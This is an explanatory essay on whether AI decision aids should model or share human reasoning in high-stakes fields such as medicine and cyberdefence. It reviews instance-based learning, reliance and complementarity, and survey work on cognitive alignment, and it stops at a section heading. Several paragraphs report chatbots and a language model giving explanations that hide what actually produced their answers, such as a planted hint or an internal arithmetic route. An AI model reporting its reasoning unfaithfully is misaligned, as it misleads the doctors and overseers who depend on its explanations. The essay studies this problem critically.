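# Should AI decision aids think like people? Human-like systems and human judgement when the stakes are high

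## Decision aids, human-likeness and reliance: the terms of the debate

A decision aid is a system that gives information, advice or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a program might mark a spot on the lung in a chest scan and recommend a biopsy. The radiologist then examines the whole scan and decides whether to order one. Researchers disagree about how closely such a program should resemble the person it advises. Some hold that it should model or share human reasoning, because people could then understand its advice and because a system that models people can predict their mistakes. Others hold that it should differ from people, because a system with the same weaknesses as the radiologist will miss the same things.

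The program counts as an aid because the radiologist makes the final decision. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define their field by that feature. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish decision aids from delegates, which decide on a person's behalf, and from autonomous systems. These distinctions are less clear in practice. A radiologist who signs every reading without looking at the scan has in fact delegated the decision, even though the program is officially an aid.

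Writers on the subject mostly convey "high stakes" by listing fields. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists healthcare, education and public administration, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, list medicine, law, hiring and lending. In all of these fields, a mistake can harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood, it is hard to undo, and the person who suffers is usually not the one who made the decision. But the stakes depend on the particular decision as well as the field, so a hospital's staff rota has low stakes compared with a biopsy.

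### Four meanings of "human-like"

People use "human-like" for at least four properties, and a system can have any one of them without the rest.

A system has a *human-like process* when it computes its answer by steps modelled on human memory, attention or reasoning. *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) describes one such design, instance-based learning. The program stores each past decision as a situation, an action and how well the action turned out. When it meets a new situation, it retrieves similar past ones, weighs their outcomes by how likely a person would be to recall them, and picks the option with the highest expected value. The retrieval formulas come from ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human cognition. Such a program may output only a choice, without reasons or a voice. Its design also does not guarantee that it chooses as people do, because,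 according to Gonzalez, some steps of the theory are still too vague to program.

*Human-like prediction* means reproducing what people would choose, by whatever means. The clearest case is a chess program called Maia. Ordinary chess engines look for the best move; McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg asked instead, "What move will a human play?" They took the neural-network design of AlphaZero, a superhuman engine, trained it on games between people on the website Lichess, and removed the search through future positions on which engines normally depend. The resulting models predicted human moves much better than the engines did, and each of the nine versions did best on players near the skill level it had trained on. (Weakening a strong engine does not have this effect. Stronger versions of the engine Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than handicapped versions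 did.)

None of this required a theory of how chess players think. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the cognitive processes behind a move. The latest version, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, is stronger evidence of this. It matches 57.1% of human moves in a standard test set, and the same architecture, trained on an engine's games against itself, added more than 100 rating points to one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

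A *human-like explanation* gives the kind of reasons a person would give for an answer, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the chatbots got roughly nine in ten right. When the researchers added a hint to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct, the chatbots chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time and explained their answer. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's did in about half the cases. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen medical reasons for an answer that the hint had produced.

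Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how the model had reached 95, its reply described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

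Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it reports what actually led to the answer, which a reader cannot determine from the explanation alone. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a checklist can verify which reasons a model states, but that showing whether those reasons caused the answer requires an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six mostly small models by deleting from each exam question one of the clinical concepts that the model had cited. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. That figure probably understates how faithful the explanations are, because a diagnosis based on three good signs will still hold when any one of them is removed.

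Faithfulness is also different from human-likeness. An AI could report its reasoning with perfect accuracy even if that reasoning were unlike any human's. Keswani and colleagues describe such a system to their survey participants, as an alternative to one that reasons as a thoughtful person would.

The last of these is *human-like manner*, which means using the first person, a voice, a name or a face, or expressing doubt or feeling. A car's navigation system has a pleasant voice but almost nothing else that is human. It compares thousands of stretches of road to plan a journey, which no driver does, and it gives no reasons for its directions. Chatbots have a much more human-like manner, and patients respond to it. Afolabi and colleagues cite several studies in which patients found chatbots' medical answers empathetic and trustworthy, though these findings concern how the answers read.

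### Relying on advice too much and too little

However a decision aid works, the person using it has to judge when to follow its advice. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Interactions between AI decision support systems and human JDM* (Radovan) illustrates underreliance with a radiologist who does not use software that highlights areas of concern, often after seeing it make mistakes.

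Automation bias, an older term from research on aviation and healthcare, is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the program marks a harmless shadow on one lung and the radiologist orders a biopsy. In an omission error, the person misses something the machine did not flag, such as a tumour in the other lung. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds in an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but errors rose by 86.6% when the software was wrong.

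Automation bias and overreliance overlap but are not the same. A radiologist who studies a shadow on a scan for ten minutes and still wrongly agrees with the program has overrelied on it, but not because she failed to check.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat it as the central goal of joint work between people and AI. Steyvers and Kumar note that many experiments meet a much lower standard, in which people with the AI do better than people without it, simply because the AI was better than they were. A person can meet that lower standard by always following the AI's advice, which raises the question of why the person is needed, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

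An invented example shows how these quantities fit together. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each decide whether 100 scans call for a biopsy. The radiologist alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. When they work together, the radiologist accepts 76 of the AI's 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, the radiologist gives the right one whenever they reject a wrong one.

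| | Radiologist accepts | Radiologist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 (correct) | 4 (error) | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 14 (error) | 6 (correct) | 20 |

The pair gets 76 + 6 = 82 cases right, more than the radiologist or the AI gets alone, so the pair shows complementarity. Yet the radiologist followed the AI in 14 of the 20 cases it got wrong, an overreliance rate of 70%. The radiologist rejected the AI's answer in 4 of the 80 cases it got right, an underreliance rate of 5%.

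In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* the overreliance rate and *u* the underreliance rate, joint accuracy in a two-answer task is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). The pair beats the AI whenever the person corrects more of its errors than they introduce, here six against four. A more suspicious radiologist might reject 14 of the 20 wrong answers but also 20 of the 80 right ones. Overreliance would fall to 30%, but accuracy would also fall, to 74%. Because overreliance and improvement can occur together, a study has to measure both. Measuring only overreliance would make the second radiologist look better, while accuracy alone would not reveal the 14 patients for whom the first one followed bad advice.

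In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated monitor that prompted them correctly on 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Those with the monitor responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without. But they missed 2.44 of the six events on which the monitor was silent, while the others missed 0.18, and they obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. So the aid helped overall, but it caused errors that people without it almost never made. Following the monitor every time would have scored 88, less than one event below the average of the students who used it.

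The invented example leaves out error correlation, the degree to which the person and the AI get the same cases wrong. If the radiologist's 30 errors are independent of the AI's 20, both get about six scans wrong, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get about 94 right. If the unaided radiologist's errors include all 20 of the AI's, that maximum drops to 80, and choosing between the two is no better than using the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar separate two ways for complementarity to fail. Either there was no potential for it, because one party was much better and the errors overlapped too much, or the person relied on the AI in the wrong cases and the potential went unused.

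### From Turing to language models

Gonzalez counts building human-like programs among the first goals of artificial intelligence, citing Alan Turing in 1950 and Herbert Simon in 1983. Simon had argued since the 1950s that people do not maximise anything when they choose, because they lack the time and memory to do so. A program that imitated them would have to share those limits.

Medical advisory systems of the following decades drew less on psychology and more on textbook knowledge. ONCOCIN, designed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to advise on the treatment of cancer patients, ran on explicit rules and a hand-built knowledge base. It had no human manner, and Radovan describes it as resembling a digitised paper form with suggestions already filled in.

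Statistical learning then replaced most of the hand-written rules. Developers train neural networks by adjusting them until their answers to many examples match the known correct ones, or by rewarding them for success. Neither method requires the network to solve a problem the way a person would. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself. The new systems were much more accurate than the old ones, but it was often very hard to tell why they gave a particular answer.

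Developers train language models on human writing, so the models produce human-like explanations and a human-like manner without anyone having to build these in. Many now also show a reasoning trace, the written steps before or beside the answer. The underlying process may still differ from human thinking, and Keswani and colleagues cite several comparisons that found frequent differences.

### The views and what divides them

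Cleotilde Gonzalez and Hoda Heidari argue for cognitive AI, their term for systems built on models of how people remember, learn and choose. They consider it essential to complementarity when decisions come in a series and each one changes the next. Keswani and colleagues also want AI that reasons like people, but their claim concerns trust more than performance. They ask for cognitive alignment, which means that the AI's reasoning matches the reasoning its user follows or would endorse, and is faithfully reported to the user. They argue that some people and institutions may be unwilling to rely on anything else when the stakes are high.

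*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* disputes the first of these, arguing that the line between cognitive AI and ordinary data-driven AI matters little in practice because systems trained on records of human behaviour already pick up human-like properties. It favours AI that adds to human abilities instead of copying them. The camps overlap. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* proposes combining cognitive AI with "machine AI", and Gonzalez wrote in 2023 that people need both optimal algorithms to advise them and cognitive ones that predict what they will do.

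Some of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether a system modelled on people makes the same errors as they do on the same cases, which would limit what the two can achieve together. Another is why people follow wrong advice. If they cannot understand the machine, one that reasons and talks like a person should help them catch its mistakes, but if they have stopped checking its advice, that familiarity could make them even less likely to check.

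## The case for AI that models how people decide

In *A cognitive approach toward human-AI complementarity in dynamic decision making*, a 2025 article in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University argue that cognitive AI is essential to human-AI complementarity in dynamic decisions, where each choice changes the next. The article is a position piece, "not an empirical defense-game result", as Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) note in *Bounded Reasoning*, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Gonzalez's 2023 paper presents the proposed model and much of the reasoning.

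A doctor adjusting a slow-acting drug faces decisions of this kind. She raises the dose on Monday, sees no change, and raises it again on Tuesday. When the patient reacts on Thursday, she cannot tell which increase caused the reaction, and the illness has changed in the meantime. Psychologists study such problems with simulated tasks, such as commanding a team of firefighters. In the results that Gonzalez reviews, people do not always improve with practice, and they can fall short of the best possible performance even with full and immediate feedback, unlimited time and strong incentives. Long delays between an action and its result make performance worse.

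Anyone who designs an aid for this doctor has to assume something about what she will do with its advice. Economics and game theory offer the convenient assumption that she is rational, meaning that she remembers everything, revises her beliefs correctly and picks the option with the highest expected value. Gonzalez argues that help designed for such a user fits a real one poorly. A real doctor who has been told that the drug takes three days to work may give that warning little weight after a few patients have done well, whereas a rational one would need to hear it only once. The aid cannot anticipate this unless it contains a model that roughly reproduces how she forgets, errs and learns. With such a model, it could predict when she is about to make a mistake.

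Gonzalez herself asks why anyone should build a machine that makes human mistakes. She answers that an optimal algorithm should give the advice, because people in these tasks often fail to find the best action. The cognitive algorithm instead models the person to help the aid decide when and how to step in. In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues add that a system that tracks the user's thinking could also change how it presents the options. They also imagine AI as an autonomous teammate, which would be more than a decision aid because the person would no longer make every final decision.

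### Instance-based learning, step by step

Gonzalez proposes a cognitive algorithm called instance-based learning, which works from stored memories of past decisions. Suppose a patient's readings have dipped slightly and the doctor can either wait or act. The program simulates her decision in four steps.

For recognition, the program compares the patient with the cases in its memory. If none is similar enough, it uses a rule of thumb or expectations that the programmers entered at the start.

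*Judgement.* For each option, the program works out how readily each remembered outcome comes to mind. This quantity is the outcome's activation:

A = ln Σ (t − tⱼ)^(−d)

Here t is the present time, each tⱼ is a time at which the outcome occurred, and d is the rate of forgetting. A frequent outcome adds many terms to the sum and a recent one adds a large term, so frequency and recency both raise activation. The program then converts activations into probabilities of recall:

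Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Aⱼ/τ)

The parameter τ, called the temperature, controls how far the most active memory dominates. A low temperature gives that memory nearly all the probability, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. The value of the option is the average of the remembered outcomes xᵢ, weighted by their probabilities of recall:

V = Σ Pᵢxᵢ

Gonzalez calls this last operation blending, because the program merges its memories into one expectation instead of acting on a single case.

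The program evaluates one option at a time and keeps the best so far in short-term memory. After each evaluation, it either continues searching or stops and chooses the option with the highest V.

*Feedback.* The program stores the result when it arrives. If that happens only after several actions, the program has to divide the credit or blame among them. Some versions use temporal-difference learning, which predicts the value of each intermediate situation and corrects the predictions as events unfold.

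The full formula for activation has two more terms, one for similarity and one for noise. Seow, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the prediction of individual engagement in recommendations using cognitive models*, write it as follows:

A = ln Σ (t − tⱼ)^(−d) + μ Σ wₖ(Simₖ − 1) + σξ

Simₖ measures how alike the remembered and present situations are on some feature k, such as the patient's age, and equals 1 for an exact match. Any mismatch makes the term negative, so the memory is harder to recall. The weight wₖ is how much the person attends to that feature, and μ scales the whole penalty. The noise term, σξ, adds a random amount to each activation, so two doctors with identical histories can decide differently, as can one doctor on two different days.

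### A worked case

In this example, we ignore similarity and noise and set d = 0.5 and τ = 0.354. (Modellers often set τ to σ√2, so this temperature corresponds to σ = 0.25.) It is now time 10. The doctor waited with similar patients at times 1, 8 and 9. The patient at time 1 deteriorated badly, which counts as −50. The other two recovered without treatment, which counts as +10 each. Acting always counts as 0.

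| Outcome of waiting | Times | Activation | Probability of recall | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 8 and 9 | ln(2^−0.5 + 1^−0.5) = 0.53 | 0.99 | 9.90 |
| −50 | 1 | ln(9^−0.5) = −1.10 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The plain average for waiting is (10 + 10 − 50)/3 = −10, so on this record the doctor should act. But the model gives the bad memory only about one chance in a hundred of coming to mind, and it values waiting at about 9.4. It therefore predicts that she will wait. An aid that runs both calculations will find that they disagree, and that is when it should warn her. An aid that simply passed on the cognitive model's preference would tell her to wait, which is the very mistake it is supposed to prevent. (Three patients are a thin basis for medical advice. A real aid would estimate the value of waiting from many more, and would use the doctor's own three cases only to predict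 what she will do.)

Forgetting explains only part of the result. With no forgetting (d = 0) and a temperature of 1 (τ = 1), the formulas give the plain average of −10. Forgetting alone raises V to about 0.2. Lowering the temperature alone raises it to about 2.6, because a low temperature exaggerates the advantage of the more frequent outcome. Together they raise it to 9.4. This fits what Gonzalez describes as a key finding about choices from experience, that people act as if rare events were rarer than they are. Prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between gambles with stated odds, predicts that people act as if rare events were more common than they are.

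Suppose the doctor waits at time 10 and the patient deteriorates. At time 11 the model gives the bad outcome a 52% chance of being recalled and values waiting at about −21, close to the plain average, which is now −20. It predicts that she will act without prompting. A warning at time 10 could have prevented the deterioration, but by time 11 she would learn nothing new from one.

### Tests in cyberdefence

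The most detailed test with real people used a game about stealing data. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) asked players to act as a company employee hacking into computers. On each of 100 turns, the player picked one of six computers, two of which had a security analyst watching them. The player then often saw a warning that the chosen computer was being watched, and could attack anyway or withdraw for zero points. Half of these warnings were bluffs. An algorithm from game theory had set the rate of bluffing so that attacking after a warning gained the player nothing on average. At that rate, a perfectly rational player would withdraw.

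Such a thief would attack on 33% of turns. The 100 people who played attacked on almost 80%, and still attacked more than 70% of the time after a warning. An instance-based model of the player matched the human attack rate closely, with a typical error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the model, players who called a bluff and won remembered the win and so expected to win again.

The researchers then used the model to design a better defence. A simplified version of the model used each player's recent wins and losses to estimate how likely that player was to ignore the next warning. When the benefit seemed to outweigh the drawbacks, the defence stopped bluffing for ten turns, so that anyone who ignored a warning would lose points and start to believe the warnings again. This defence made 99 new players heed warnings more often, but the defender's score improved only marginally.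 The defence sent fewer warnings while it wasn't bluffing, which left players free to attack unwatched computers.

The model had predicted a much better result. It failed to account for about 44% of the players, who attacked on at least 95% of turns regardless of the warnings. Many of them later said that they had ignored the warnings or always attacked. When the researchers built a version of the model that left out the warnings, it attacked on 96% of turns, much as these players did. This gives the theory of memory some support, but the researchers changed the model after seeing the data and did not test a defence based on the new version.

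Gonzalez cites another cyberdefence study, by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2022, on masking, which means disguising the features of machines on a network. Algorithms found better solutions when they used accurate predictions of human choices than when they assumed people were rational, though she gives no figures for the improvement. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* had earlier found that people generally preferred safer options, a preference that a defender could exploit.

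All of this work uses the cognitive model to predict an opponent and so mislead them more effectively. It supports Gonzalez's claim that assuming rationality leads to poorly fitted designs, but gives much weaker support to the claim that modelling a person helps that person. The same knowledge of when people forget and misjudge could be used to help them or to mislead them.

In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), an instance-based program defended a simulated network against two attack programs. People later did the same task, and their decisions resembled the program's. The program gave the human defenders no help, so the study tested only how well it predicted their decisions.

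To test whether forecasts would help people defend a network, Aref and colleagues had 80 software and IT services workers protect a network of six points for 40 rounds against a program that learned where to attack. Half saw only the payoffs and the results of each round. The other half also saw forecasts of how the attack was likely to move, based on cognitive hierarchy theory, which describes how many steps ahead people reason about one another. Overall, the forecasts did not reliably increase the amount of data protected.

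That result is not strong evidence against cognitive AI. The forecasts came from a theory other than instance-based learning and were about the attacker, so the display did not adapt to the defender's memory or mistakes. The study could also have missed a modest benefit. It had a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, participants chose which version of the game to join, and at most one of the six points could fall in a round, which kept everyone's score near the top of the scale.

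### Tests in a health programme and in rescue teams

Seow and colleagues applied instance-based learning to a public health problem. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation, sends automated messages about maternal and infant care to pregnant women and new mothers. Many eventually stop listening. Staff can phone only some of them to win them back, so the programme has to decide whom to call each week.

The researchers used real records of 210 mothers. They built a separate instance-based model for each mother from her first 25 weeks, using how much of each message she listened to as the outcome. For comparison, they trained a single LSTM, a neural network for sequences of data, on the records of all 210 together. Both methods then predicted how much each mother would listen over the next 14 weeks, one week at a time. The average error was 0.23 for the instance-based models and 0.32 for the LSTM.

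The researchers only simulated the decisions about whom to call. Each method chose six mothers a week, and the researchers counted how many of the 210 stayed engaged, on average, over the test period.

| How the simulated programme chose whom to call | Mothers engaged |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 61.05% |
| Each mother in turn | 55.65% |
| Instance-based models | 55.58% |
| At random | 54.29% |
| No calls | 46.22% |

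The method that predicted mothers' behaviour better was worse at allocating calls, and did no better than calling each mother in turn. Seow and colleagues suspect that their simulator caused this. Nobody knows how a mother would have responded to a call she never received, so they trained another LSTM to simulate the response, and one LSTM may be good at predicting another. That is plausible, but the study's design suggests a further explanation. None of the 210 mothers received a call during the weeks used to measure accuracy. The models therefore proved better at predicting how mothers behave without a call, whereas choosing whom to call depends on predicting how each would respond to one.

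The study supports one practical advantage its authors hoped for. The mothers fell into three types based on the weights in their individual models: 62 whose listening depended on how recently someone had called, 66 whose listening followed consistent patterns from week to week, and 82 whose listening mostly stayed the same. When the researchers trained a separate LSTM on each type, these models did better than a single LSTM trained on everyone for 70 of the 105 test mothers, although the average error was about the same. A programme could use such differences to decide how often to call and for how long.

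A field trial could settle whether the simulator was at fault, and other allocation methods have already been tested this way. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports on five years of SAHELI, a system that uses a restless bandit to schedule calls to mothers. A restless bandit is a mathematical method for dividing scarce help among people whose condition changes whether or not they receive it. Large field studies found sustained improvements in engagement and statistically significant changes in important health behaviours. SAHELI learns from data how mothers are likely to behave, without simulating their memories. Cognitive models have not yet shown comparable results in this setting.

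There is even less evidence for rescue teams. Cai and colleagues describe instance-based agents that infer a partner's hidden preferences while the two work together. They report that "recent simulations" showed human–AI pairs coordinating better in a victim-rescue task when the AI could do this. They give no sample size, comparison or measure of the gain, and they do not make clear whether the human partners were real or simulated.

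None of these tests covers the worked case, where an aid models the person it advises and warns them when they are likely to make a mistake. The decision-makers were the defender in the cyberdefence study and the programme's staff in the health studies, but the models predicted the behaviour of attackers and mothers. The rescue agents come closest, because they model a partner. *CoAX* (2026) is also a step towards this kind of aid, because it uses instance-based learning to model how users understand an AI's explanations.

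An aid of that kind would need to predict its user well, and Gonzalez is optimistic that it could. In an interview for *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans* (Bittel, 2026), she explained that a cognitive model may start at little better than chance, but that in some controlled tasks it predicted up to 95% of a person's choices after a few dozen decisions. How impressive this is depends on the task. In the data-stealing game, always predicting "attack" would have been right at least 95% of the time for about 44% of the players in the second experiment, with no theory of memory. Needing a few dozen decisions may also be a problem when the stakes are high. A doctor may meet a particular emergency only a few times in her career, so the aid would have the least data in the cases where a warning mattered most. Cranford and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to track a person's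 actions at all outside the laboratory.

### Where the theory is incomplete

Gonzalez says that much of instance-based learning remains unsettled, and that recognition and feedback are its least developed parts. Both matter to the case for AI that models how people decide.

Recognition depends on which features of a situation a person notices and how they judge whether two situations are alike. Models often use a simple formula in which similarity falls steadily with distance. Gonzalez writes that researchers still need to establish whether people's judgements work this way and how they vary with context. In the case of the players who ignored the warnings, the researchers had a good account of how memories fade but had wrongly assumed that everyone was paying attention to the warning. A hospital aid could fail in the same way if it assumed that a doctor was weighing a test result she never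 looks at.

Delayed feedback is a more serious gap, because it is a large part of the reason for wanting a cognitive model. Gonzalez describes work on how people assign credit for late results as still at an early stage, although models using temporal-difference learning have learned in ways similar to people in several tasks. The tests in cyberdefence and maternal health do not help much here, because neither resembles the case of the doctor who has changed the dose twice more before the first change takes effect. Players learned the result of an attack at once, and the health programme recorded each mother's listening every week.

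Gonzalez also criticises the usual test of whether a model is human-like. Most researchers compare its choices with people's, often only on average, and conclude from a close match that the model works as people do. But different processes can lead to the same choices. She wants researchers to compare models with individuals, and to test the steps as well as the outcomes, such as which memories a person drew on and whether the model makes the same errors for the same reasons.

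Aref and colleagues found two differences between human and automated defenders that an average score would not have shown. Humans protected more data at the beginning and end of the game but less in rounds 11 to 20, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different rounds. Humans were also more likely to defend the same point again after a success than after a failure, a pattern the automated defenders did not show.

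In the worked case, the aid needs only to predict that the doctor will wait, and a network trained on the records of many doctors might do that as well as a model of how the doctor decides. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* makes a similar objection. Gonzalez can best answer it by pointing to new situations and scarce data. She notes that models made for one task often fail on closely related ones, whereas instance-based learning applies the same few equations to many tasks. Because the theory already specifies how memory works, a modeller can also fit it to one person from a short history, as Seow and colleagues did with 25 weeks of records per mother.

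The comparison is only a modest test of this answer, though. The LSTM was trained on records of 210 mothers when records of 12,000 existed, and the LSTM design dates from 1997. A fairer test would compare the cognitive models with a current network trained on all the data, and include situations new to both.

### The 2026 restatements

Gonzalez's more recent work gives ordinary data-driven AI a larger role. *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, which she wrote with Tailia Malloy, sets out four ways of joining this "machine AI" to cognitive AI. One is to align a neural network's numerical representations with the way people represent the same things. This could help with recognition, since a network might supply a better measure of which cases a doctor would find alike. Machine AI could also translate a person's goals into a form that a cognitive model can use. Cognitive models, in turn, could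 produce human-like data for training machine AI. The most ambitious proposal is for the two kinds of system to adapt to each other over time.

The framework that Gonzalez, Heidari and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026 moves further from emulating human thinking. It treats reasoning, memory and attention as the basic functions of a team and assigns each part of them to whichever partner, human or AI, performs it better. AI should store past decisions, retrieve them reliably and monitor large streams of data without tiring. People should interpret unusual cases, settle conflicts between values and answer for the result. The AI is useful partly because it does not forget as people do, and the framework works without a model of how the user forgets.

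Aarti Singh, who directs the institute where Gonzalez is research co-director, gives Bittel a similar example. She suggests that designers of cancer screening systems could use AI specifically to flag cases the radiologist may have missed, because a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm. Designers would need to know how much harm each kind of error does. A model of the individual radiologist might improve the system, but Singh's proposal does not require one.

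These positions are compatible with the 2023 argument, which always included optimal algorithms, but they weaken the claim that cognitive AI is essential. If some teams can reach complementarity through a sensible division of labour, a model of the user is one method among several, and its value will depend on the task. The case for it is still strongest when one person makes a long series of similar decisions, the aid can observe the results, and the person's errors follow a pattern.

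Gonzalez and colleagues describe the evidence for complementarity as mixed and dependent on context, with much of it coming from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. They call for long-term field studies and for measuring both a team's performance and how it works, including how it divides labour and how often it recovers from errors. The same institute's September 2026 workshop was about a related problem. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshops & Events*, developers mostly test AI on single exchanges and fixed preferences, while many failures appear only after people have worked with a system for some time.

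## The case for AI that reasons as its user would

Gonzalez and Heidari want AI to model its user so that the two make better decisions together. Keswani and colleagues start by asking whether the user would hand over a decision at all. One of their examples is a doctor who decides which dying patient will receive a donated kidney. Her hospital requires her to leave the decision to an AI, but she can choose between two systems that make similar decisions. One decides as she would when calm and rested, while the other uses a method she understands but finds foreign.

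Supporters of cognitive alignment argue that many people would prefer a system that decides as they would, and that some may trust no other kind. For a system that assists a doctor, the standard is her considered judgement, meaning how she would reason with enough time and information. An AI that copied her decisions at the end of a night shift would not meet that standard.

The argument applies most strongly to AI delegates, because they act without the user. A doctor who makes the final decision can overrule a decision aid whose reasoning she dislikes. She may also care about the reasons themselves, and object to an AI that gives a kidney to the right patient on grounds she considers wrong.

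Keswani and colleagues also expect familiar reasoning to be easier to follow, because people tend to interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own. They cite a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, in which dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations of melanoma diagnoses overlapped more with their own. But they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether people understand familiar reasoning better.

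### What people said they wanted

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about whether they want AI to think like them, and analysed 142 of the responses. Participants read about three imaginary types of AI and were told to assume that all three were equally accurate. A process-hidden AI could not accurately explain how it reached its answer. A machine-reasoning AI could, but its reasoning might feel foreign. A human-reasoning AI could also explain its answer accurately, and it approached problems as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

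Most participants (86.6%) could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI, though that is a low bar. When given 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning AI for five, including medical allocation, advice on moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud, and towards the process-hidden AI for scheduling meetings and forecasting the weather.

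The wording probably helped the human-reasoning AI, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering than "foreign". The bail result is also limited evidence about decision aids because the question was about "your eligibility for parole or bail", so participants were imagining themselves as defendants. Their answers suggest how people would like a court to judge them, but not what a judge would want from an AI.

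The answers to the kidney questions fit the argument better. Participants imagined being a hospital administrator who uses AI to allocate kidneys when staff are short. They ranked six systems, and most gave first place to a human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and that they could modify. The same AI without the option to modify it came second, ahead of a machine-reasoning AI that was equally easy to understand and that they could modify. Ease of understanding therefore cannot fully explain the preference for human reasoning. The participants were members of the public, and people who allocate kidneys might answer differently.

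Participants also rated how much five qualities would increase their trust in an AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, once for low-stakes and once for high-stakes situations. All five mattered more when the stakes were high:

| Quality of the AI | Average increase from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Explains clearly how it will decide | 0.80 |
| Corrects systematic errors the user would make | 0.76 |
| Carries out its strategy accurately and reliably | 0.65 |
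| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would with enough time and information | 0.37 |

The increase was smallest for deciding as the user would, at about half the increase for correcting the user's errors. Participants could want both without contradicting themselves, because more time and information would remove some errors. But a doctor may have a bias she would never notice however long she thought, and an AI that corrected it would no longer be reasoning as she would.

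### Two obstacles, and how to learn a doctor's reasoning

According to Keswani and colleagues, current methods cannot produce AI that reasons as its user would, partly because nobody can verify whether its explanations are faithful. Developers usually train a model on people's choices. If the model is a neural network, the available tools can indicate which factors mattered most in one decision, but not how the whole process works. Language models explain their choices, but often unfaithfully. Training a model on written principles doesn't solve this, because the model may cite a principle that played no part in the decision.

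The other obstacle is that a model can be readable and still reason unlike a person. Several research teams have modelled moral choices as weighted sums, giving each patient points for each relevant fact and choosing the patient with the highest total. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation, found that many people instead use rules with thresholds.

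Suppose a doctor must decide which of two patients gets a kidney. If one would gain at least five more years of life than the other, she chooses that patient. Otherwise, she chooses whoever has waited longer.

| | Patient A's advantage | Patient B's advantage | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 more years of life | 6 months longer on the waiting list | B |
| Case 2 | 5 more years of life | 10 years longer on the waiting list | A |

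Let *g* be the points for each year of life gained and *w* the points for each year of waiting. A weighted sum matches her choice in case 1 only if 0.5*w* > 4*g*, so *w* must be more than eight times *g*. It matches her choice in case 2 only if 5*g* > 10*w*, so *w* must be less than half of *g*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. A weighted sum might still predict most of her decisions, because pairs of patients like these may be rare. But it would rely on a trade-off that she doesn't make, since in a weighted sum a long enough wait can always make up for fewer years of life.

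Keswani and colleagues propose first using interviews and experiments to find out what kinds of rule people use for a particular decision. Developers would then restrict the model to rules of that kind. The doctor would make her choices and explain each one, then see the rule the model had learned, which she could edit.

Her account may be wrong, so the researchers would check it. They could hide the facts about each patient and record which ones she uncovers first, track her eye movements, or change a fact she calls decisive and see whether her choice changes. If she says age doesn't matter but keeps choosing younger patients, the system would point out the conflict and ask whether she wants to change the rule or her decisions.

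Keswani and colleagues note that people may not know at first how they want to decide, and that their choices can shift over time. The questions may then partly create the reasoning that the AI is meant to copy. That might be welcome if the doctor ends up with a rule she can defend, but it makes it hard to tell when the model has captured her reasoning correctly.

### An earlier argument from safety

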